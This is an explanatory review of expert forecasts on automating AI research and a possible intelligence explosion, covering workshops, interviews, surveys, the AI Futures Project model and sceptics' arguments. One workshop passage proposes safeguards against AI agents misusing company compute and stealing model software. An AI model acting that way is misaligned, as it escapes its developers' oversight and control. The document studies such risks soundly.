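Their main disagreement is about what happens if companies try to automate the whole research process. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI systems can do all of it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold progress back, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The article gives the views of only six people, but their agreement is still informative because they had good reason to emphasise their differences.

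An earlier two-day workshop focused on safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it brought together 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several jurisdictions. Several co-authors work at Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The participants generally agreed that automation could weaken human oversight, and that rapid improvement could outpace governments and help dangerous capabilities spread.

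The group proposed two thresholds. A company crosses the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power. It crosses the second when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By that point, the company should promptly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks and protect its software from theft, including by its own AI systems.

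Clymer and colleagues say that most of these safety practices need more than two years of preparation, but they do not forecast when companies will cross either threshold. They are "highly uncertain" whether rapid improvement will happen and say that AI may never reach the second threshold. The workshop is therefore evidence that people from different countries and professions can agree on precautions, but not that they expect an explosion.

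### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews preserve more of the disagreement among experts than group statements, which tend to settle on wording everyone can accept. In 2024, Owen asked eight AI researchers and engineers about the following five years. Two predicted that AI agents would be able to turn plain-language descriptions into working code and experiments, which could automate half or more of the researchers' own work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four fell in between. All eight expected automation to focus on coding, debugging and other implementation work, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results.

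Two years later, the optimists appear to have been more accurate about coding. According to Severin Field, who later ran a larger set of interviews, Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools. But Anthropic also says this probably does not make them eight times as productive, so the figure does not show whether the pessimist's limit on productivity was too low.

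For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

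Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. But 16 of the 25 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. At least 11 of these sceptics must therefore have also counted automation among the most severe and urgent risks, which makes sense if they thought that even an unlikely explosion would be very dangerous.

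Field's own later account of the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), adds that 12 of the 21 people with a clear view expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Others thought AI would first need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or research taste. Compute was the constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews, followed by data, in five. Like Owen's interviewees, many expected ideas to be harder to automate than experiments. Two of them argued that AI systems can already produce plenty of ideas, and that telling good ones from bad is harder.

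Field and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep advanced research systems increasingly to themselves. By a stricter count, ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and the shortage of chips, since serving customers leaves a company less computing power for its own research. Those who expected release mostly cited companies' need for revenue and investment.

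Most of the researchers from leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics were more divided and more often saw major obstacles. All the researchers from leading companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, but one PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Field's interviewees offered three explanations for this difference. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join AI companies, company researchers have seen progress exceed expectations at first hand, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. The second would be a reason for outsiders to give company researchers' views more weight, and the other two would be reasons to give them less. The interviews cannot show which explanation matters most, and with only seven current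 company researchers and nine academics, a few different participants could have changed the pattern. The division is also not absolute, since the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on a possible intelligence explosion with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

These numbers do not measure the share of AI researchers who hold each view. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through specialist workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. They deliberately sought out dissenters, but people with no interest in the subject had little reason to agree to an interview. One researcher identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to classify some of the answers. The interviewers defined AI systems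 for automating research broadly, as systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, so some answers may be about much less than full automation.

More people have since expressed a view, though in less detail. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The concern therefore extends well beyond the few who agreed to interviews, but the statement did not measure how many employees disagreed or how likely the signatories thought full automation was.

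### Putting numbers on an acceleration

The most direct survey question about speed comes from a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). The study surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

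Participants estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was more likely in post-training, the work that improves a model after its main training run, than in the growth of physical computing.

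A threefold acceleration would be dramatic but milder than an intelligence explosion, since a year's progress would still take four months. The deadline also makes the question demanding, because if progress continued at its old pace throughout 2027, five years' worth would have to happen in 2028 alone. Someone who was sure that a threefold acceleration would begin in 2029 should have answered 0%.

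METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Even then, both groups would still consider a threefold acceleration by the deadline unlikely. The experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

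The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small, some participants seem to have understood the concepts differently, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

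The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger and repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

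In late 2025, one round of the survey looked at AI research and development. Its main results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, are forecasts of indirect signs of an explosion. The median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, and the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. These forecasts give little sign that the panel expected companies to replace most of their researchers soon. But hiring and company values also depend on the wider economy, so they are a poor substitute for a forecast of how fast research will progress.

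### How the wording changes the answer

Forecasts that look contradictory may be about different events. The table compares four forecasts. The last two come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey of the LEAP panel in April and May 2026.

| Event | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all human tasks, including AI research | AI researchers in a survey that Owen cites | 2044 or earlier |
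| Strong AGI, as defined in Asterisk | Three *AI 2027* authors, November 2025 | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| A commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | LEAP panel, 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| AI achieves 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours | LEAP panel, 2026 | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) |

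None of these forecasts is about full automation of AI research alone. The third event requires AI to outperform lawyers, accountants and every other kind of office professional. A company could automate its own research years earlier, so a median of 2050 does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the 2030s. The 2050 date also assumes that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies a chance of roughly half that, or 40%, by 2050. The fourth event is much easier, since a system could complete a day's programming reliably without being able to run a research project.

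Definitions based on a company's dependence on AI also differ. Clymer and colleagues' first threshold compares the loss of AI agents with the loss of half of a company's software engineers and researchers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead forecasts an "Automated Coder", which its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a higher threshold for programming, but it leaves out the rest of research.

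Even small differences in wording can matter. Owen notes that the survey behind the 2044 date produced different results when the question was phrased differently, and that individual answers ranged from years to centuries. A similar problem arose with the LEAP panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality, but the first report presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two differ because a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

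### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was less impressive than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, it meant solving only five of 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them. But the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

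Something similar happened with time horizons in 2026. When the spring survey began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel also slightly raised its expectations for AI's impact in 2040. On a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

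The *AI 2027* forecasters at first moved their dates later. When they published the scenario in April 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, and that November they gave dates two to four years later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it had fully automated coding.

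These revisions are compatible with the panel's mistakes, because benchmark scores can rise faster than expected while research speeds up less than expected. A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may still have been right about the gain in research speed.

The AI Futures Project has since changed direction again, slightly shortening its timelines in August 2026. Pistillo and colleagues cite a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

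## The case that AI progress will speed up sharply

People who expect a sharp acceleration make two claims. They think that AI systems will soon do most or all of AI research, and that the gains will then compound. The fullest versions of the case come from Chan and colleagues and from the AI Futures Project, and their shared argument has five premises:

1. AI research is digital work, and its results are often quick to check.
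2. AI companies have better data on this work, and know more about it, than on any other.
3. Competition pushes them to automate it as fast as they can.
4. Once a system can do a researcher's job, a company can run millions of copies of it.
5. The copies build better systems, which makes the workforce larger, faster or more skilled, and the process repeats.

Quick checking, good data and competition are reasons to expect AI research to be automated soon. There is also reason to expect that automation would then change the pace of progress, because of copying and repetition.

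### Why automation might come early

Unlike much of the world's work, most AI research does not depend on materials, places or other people. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI agent can change some code, observe the result and identify which changes speed up its own progress. This quick feedback also makes it easier to train the agent by reinforcement learning, a method that recent AI progress in mathematics and coding has relied on.

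*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how far the method has gone in software engineering (SWE). The author had expected AI progress to slow slightly in 2026 but, partly because of these results, came to expect it to be faster than in 2025. An important limit is that these tasks are easy to verify. A programmer can test code in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a team chose the right research question.

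AI companies also have an advantage in automating their own work. To automate accountancy, a company has to collect examples from accountants, but it already has its own code and experiment records. Toner and colleagues add that a company's researchers know their models' strengths and can choose tasks to suit them. A successful researcher at the CSET workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

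Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive developers to automate as fast as possible, even if they dislike the consequences. One academic whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Another interviewee, formerly at a leading AI company, suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Governments could weaken this incentive, or companies could agree to slow down. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has therefore made its forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible.

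Chan and colleagues conclude that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also extend METR's time-horizon trend, in an extrapolation they call tentative. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that take people several months.

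### How large the workforce could be

Chan and colleagues' estimate of an automated workforce comes from a single division. They calculate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, per day. To estimate how many tokens a day of research requires, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives:

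10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The result is 20 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, because a day of research might need ten times more or fewer tokens than they assume.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It could cost far more if it were a larger model or had to reason for longer. The estimate also counts eight hours of a model's output as a day of expert work, but the benchmark runs measured how much text the models wrote, not whether they achieved as much as a top researcher would have. The figure of 20 million therefore applies to a future system that matches an expert and uses no more tokens than the models in the benchmark. Running that many copies would leave OpenAI with no inference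 compute for its customers.

The conclusion holds despite some large errors in the assumptions. If an expert-level system takes 100 times as much compute to run as assumed, and the company gives research only a tenth of its inference compute, the central estimate falls to 20,000 researchers, which is still a huge research staff. But the bottom of the range falls to 2,000, which would add little to a leading company's existing staff.

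Twenty million copies of one model would also not be 20 million independent researchers, because they have the same training and so are likely to have similar ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers can duplicate each other's efforts, can find valuable projects hard to divide, and have to solve some problems in sequence. The copies would also share one supply of experimental compute, leaving very little for each.

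Researchers' quality could matter more than their number, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. This is a reason to doubt the headcount, but Chan and colleagues also say it could make progress faster than their calculations imply, because a more capable system could make discoveries that no number of weaker copies would.

### Why the gains might compound

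Chan and colleagues argue that a larger workforce would speed up AI progress because a smaller one would slow it down. If AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. This is plausible, but losing researchers can slow progress more than adding them speeds it up, just as extra cooks don't help a restaurant once all its stoves are in use.

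Feedback loops are also common in technology. Better computer chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because, under full automation, a better AI system would speed up all of the research that produces its successor, whereas chip-design software speeds up only part of an engineer's job.

They estimate that, under full automation, even today's efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The range is wide because, in the data they use, the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the task. Multiplying the workforce by 100 would take about two years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one. However, some of the fall in price came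 from better hardware. One adjustment for this leaves a factor of a little over three per year, and the same growth would then take about four years.

A growing workforce accelerates progress only if it outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues think the limited evidence favours acceleration, and in one of their calculations, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. They do not predict this outcome. They say an intelligence explosion is possible, but that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, and that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start one.

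### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project goes further and puts dates and probabilities on each step. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on OpenAI's policy team until mid-2024, when he left in what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "dramatic split". His main co-forecaster is Eli Lifland. Their December 2025 model tracks five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI system can do |
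|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher's taste and fully automate AI research |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
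| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace every programmer. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters start with METR's time-horizon trend and a guess about how long a task such an AI must be able to complete. They then adjust the date. Slower growth in compute or staff would delay it, while AI help with research would bring it forward, as would time-horizon doublings that each take less time than the last.

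In the second stage, AI systems acquire the research taste of the best human researchers. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a model really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research. The AI Futures Project treats coding and taste as separate skills. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but its compute for running them is still limited, so further progress depends increasingly on choosing better experiments.

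The third stage begins once AI has made human researchers obsolete. In some simulations, AI systems then reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more compute is available. The result depends mainly on whether the systems' research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Lifland nevertheless gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years, partly because the model also includes growth in the supply of chips. The model itself produced 26% and 43%, which he raised mainly because it leaves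 out AI's possible contribution to hardware and the rest of the economy. Much of his case for a fast transition therefore depends on more than software.

Kokotajlo expects faster improvement in research taste than Lifland does. Lifland wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that this was the biggest source of their disagreement about the later stages. If Kokotajlo changed only this estimate to match Lifland's, his forecast of the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence would lengthen from 1 year to 1.75 years.

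In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model in ways that partly offset each other. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves after seeing work by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste, although only on tasks with verifiable answers. The group also began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from many software improvements. That change made the predicted transition somewhat slower.

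### How the dates have moved

The forecasters say that only some of the model's settings rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Changes to these guesses affect their forecast dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because they had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

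On a simple extrapolation with four-month doublings, that second change moves the date about six months earlier, roughly a third of the total shift in Kokotajlo's forecast. He based the change on his impression of one model, not on a new measurement of the length of task an Automated Coder must be able to do.

In its August update, the group tried to reduce this dependence on time horizons by adding two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. The group prefers the uplift method, and its simplest version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings,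 or about 21 months, giving a date in spring 2028.

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting number. If engineers were only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the same calculation would give a date in spring 2029. A doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is longer than the roughly three and a half months the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who it suspects overestimate the benefit.

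All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies, because the same group chose the settings for every method. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed its existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. In a comment on the AI Futures Project post, a reader quoted Kokotajlo's median date for AI that at least matches top experts as November 2028, but the forecasters did not confirm this in their replies.

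### How AI 2027 has fared

The group also compares events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. He added that its detail made it less likely to come true than a vaguer forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the group raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It calculated that at 75% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The two estimates are not strictly comparable because the second left out some older predictions.

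The scenario did well on the automation of coding, which it had predicted for early 2026. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said revenue had run ahead of the scenario's predictions. The scenario did worse on politics. The group found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted. The group considers its prediction about public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it used showed no rise.

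Uplift, the measure closest to the main argument, also lagged well behind most of the others. The forecasters said in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when they published the scenario. By late 2025, the speed-up had only reached the level they had thought it was at when the year began. Accurate predictions on the other measures are little evidence about whether progress will compound, because the scenario did not predict an explosion until 2027.

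### Who expects what

OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It could reach that target without AI progress speeding up if the automated researchers ran short of compute or good ideas. A company may also set a target that it has only a modest chance of reaching, so the target is not a forecast.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives this about a 6% chance, using its author's more precise definition. Redwood has also become more optimistic about the pace of software engineering, so people can expect fast progress and still reject the companies' dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the open statement by AI company employees, which makes a claim about automation.

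Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, which forecasts that AI will soon automate most AI research and claims, more cautiously, that an intelligence explosion could follow. Two other co-authors, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and Daniel Eth of the AI Policy Institute, have studied the second claim in detail. Davidson and his colleague Houlden modelled how quickly AI could improve with no additional compute. They mainly considered efficiency gains in AI systems, which they converted into extra workers. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a better guide. Kokotajlo makes both claims most strongly, giving dates for automation and for the superintelligence he expects to follow.

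Clark, Pachocki and Amodei work for companies that benefit when investors believe automated research is close. This is a reason to discount their dates, but it does not easily explain why Clark and Pachocki put their names to a paper asking governments to consider compulsory reporting and limits on the pace of automated research. Davidson, Eth and Kokotajlo do not work for companies that sell AI. According to *AI Futures Project*, an online wiki entry, Kokotajlo's group is a nonprofit funded entirely by donations and grants. It may still attract more attention and support when its forecasts are alarming.

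Independent forecasters also rely on what the companies tell them. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to company researchers who expected automation even sooner than they did, and their August estimates of uplift drew on Anthropic's staff surveys. Any exaggeration by the companies could therefore affect forecasts made by people with no commercial interest.

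## The case that the speed-up will be modest or will fade

Most sceptics accept that AI systems help with AI research, but they doubt that this help will sharply accelerate it, or that an acceleration would quickly change the world. Some tasks may stay slow while AI speeds up the rest. Progress may also create new tasks that only people can do. Or research may accelerate inside a company while its effects outside take decades to arrive. These arguments are independent of one another, and of the worries that good ideas will get harder to find or that compute and data will run short.

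### The tasks that stay slow

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer architecture for calculating how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up. Let p be the share of the original time that this part took, and let s be how many times faster it becomes. The speed-up of the whole job is:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, 50 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding instant, the other 50 days remain and the pace doubles. If AI does 90 days of the work instantly, 10 days remain and the pace rises tenfold. But if AI makes those 90 days of work only five times faster, they still take 18 days. The whole project then takes 28 days, and the pace rises about 3.6-fold.

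Sceptics put very different values into this formula. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Arvind Narayanan said that coding and debugging had been only about a third of software engineers' work. Making that third instantaneous would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a process that is 95% automated, and warns that the last 5%, such as taste, creativity or bureaucracy, can limit its speed. That limit would still be 20 times the old pace, fast enough to fit five years of progress into three months. Amdahl's law therefore implies a modest speed-up only if a large share of the work remains unautomated, or if AI speeds up the rest only slightly.

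The relevant share is also hard to measure because it is a share of a project's elapsed time. A company may know that AI writes most of its code without knowing how long its teams spend waiting for code. Owen's interviewees said that planning takes little of a researcher's working time. Even so, a whole team can sit idle while waiting for a decision.

Nathan Lambert applies the law to the number of AI agents in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. A researcher gains a lot by using three or four agents on different parts of a problem. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem soon. Even at a company with 10,000 automated workers, progress would then depend on the intuition of a few top researchers and the time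 needed to run experiments. If he is right, most of the 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would add little.

### Whether the remaining share keeps shrinking

People who expect fast progress accept this arithmetic but expect the share of human work to shrink. If AI takes over 99% of the work instead of 90%, the limit on the speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Faster research could also help automate the remaining tasks sooner. A task that would take ten years of research to automate at the old pace would take one year at ten times that pace. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) says he expects AI to take over all of the work, which he calls a "reluctant view" because its implications are so large.

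Sceptics reply that the remaining tasks may differ in kind from those AI has already taken over. Toner and colleagues explain that today's automated tasks may be unusually easy to define, describe and assess. If so, rapid progress on them would only bring researchers sooner to the tasks AI cannot do. Faster coding might not help much, for example, if an AI system has to learn how to choose research questions from examples whose value takes years to become clear.

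Narayanan distinguishes tasks by whether someone can check the result. A company can easily measure whether a change makes a model faster or cheaper to run, so he thinks AI systems could soon make great improvements of this kind. He calls creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task", since researchers have no clear test for it.

Lambert sees a similar gap within AI research. Agents can already improve a single score, but a model with a better score is not always more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that would design AI models automatically, but he says it never changed his job. As he acknowledges, today's agents can do far more than that software, so the precedent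 is weak evidence about them.

A small experiment offers more direct evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a team including Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers. According to R&D World, the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days and $3,000 to run the models. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

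The agents failed even though they proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive. They abandoned those directions after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for running the models unspent. Their own automated reviews caught many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. This fits the view of some of Field's interviewees that telling good ideas from bad is harder than producing them.

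Two papers are a very small sample, though. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor are known for their position in this debate, and its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. An agent that leaves its budget unspent may need only better software around the model. By contrast, P-Zero Research found that Opus 5 matched experts on tests of research taste, but those tests had verifiable answers, so both results are compatible with Narayanan's dividing line.

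The same weakness can support either side. Toner and colleagues observe that when models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic may see a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame the software tools that connect the model to the computer. But the two sides make different predictions about the pace of research. Those who expect fast progress predict that it will keep rising, but if tasks that are hard to automate limit progress, it will level off even as companies report that AI is doing more and more of the work.

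### Work that progress creates

Amdahl's law assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. The expanding-pie argument is that the list grows, because each advance makes new kinds of human work necessary. Suppose again that AI instantly does 90 days of a 100-day project, but the project now also needs 30 days of new human work. It then takes 40 days, so the work goes 2.5 times as fast instead of ten times. If the list keeps growing like this, AI systems could learn every task on today's list and still not replace the researchers.

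Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs and co-organised the CSET workshop, argues in detail for something close to the "expanding pie", though he does not use the term. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, his November 2025 essay on the blog Second Thoughts, argues that large projects need skills that small ones do not, and compares two of his own projects.

In 2005, Newman and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, or about one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. At Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011, a team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years, or roughly 100 person-years, building a system that analysed data across thousands of servers. Fixing faults one at a time would not have worked at that scale, so engineers had to spot a pattern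 in a month's faults and find a single change that would prevent a whole category.

Scalyr also had to change direction after its largest customer left. After months of discussion, the team decided that its main advantage was the ability to process large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product. It then spent years building on that ability. Newman writes that he could never have managed this in 2005, and that the habits that had served him well on the first project would often have got in the way.

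He also doubts that a company can split a large project into tasks and give each to a separate agent. An engineer who finishes one part of a project understands the rest slightly better, and after twenty such lessons she may rethink the whole design. If each agent's memory disappears when its task ends, no one learns those lessons.

AI research has become more complicated. Newman quotes Lambert as recalling that post-training had two or perhaps three stages when ChatGPT launched. Teams now merge and modify many versions of a model, and work that one or two people used to manage takes several teams. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of high-quality practice environments for reinforcement learning, which few people recognised as important until they proved useful. But AI tools soon helped with that task too, according to the company employee at the CSET workshop who had generated a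 thousand environments. People will remain the bottleneck only if new human tasks appear faster than AI systems learn to do them.

METR (2026) cautions that all the tasks behind its time-horizon measure are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI system with a three-year time horizon could take over a person's three-year project.

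Newman thinks that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can handle projects of at least 100 person-years. When he wrote, the best systems succeeded at about half of two-hour tasks, so the length of task they could handle had to double about 16 times. At seven months per doubling, that takes until early 2035, and he allowed a few more years for the systems to become reliable. If each doubling took four months, full automation would arrive in the early 2030s.

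Kokotajlo uses a threshold of one year for a similar milestone, the Automated Coder. The hundredfold difference between his threshold and Newman's is six to seven doublings. Even at four months per doubling, they could agree about the trend and still disagree by more than two years about the date.

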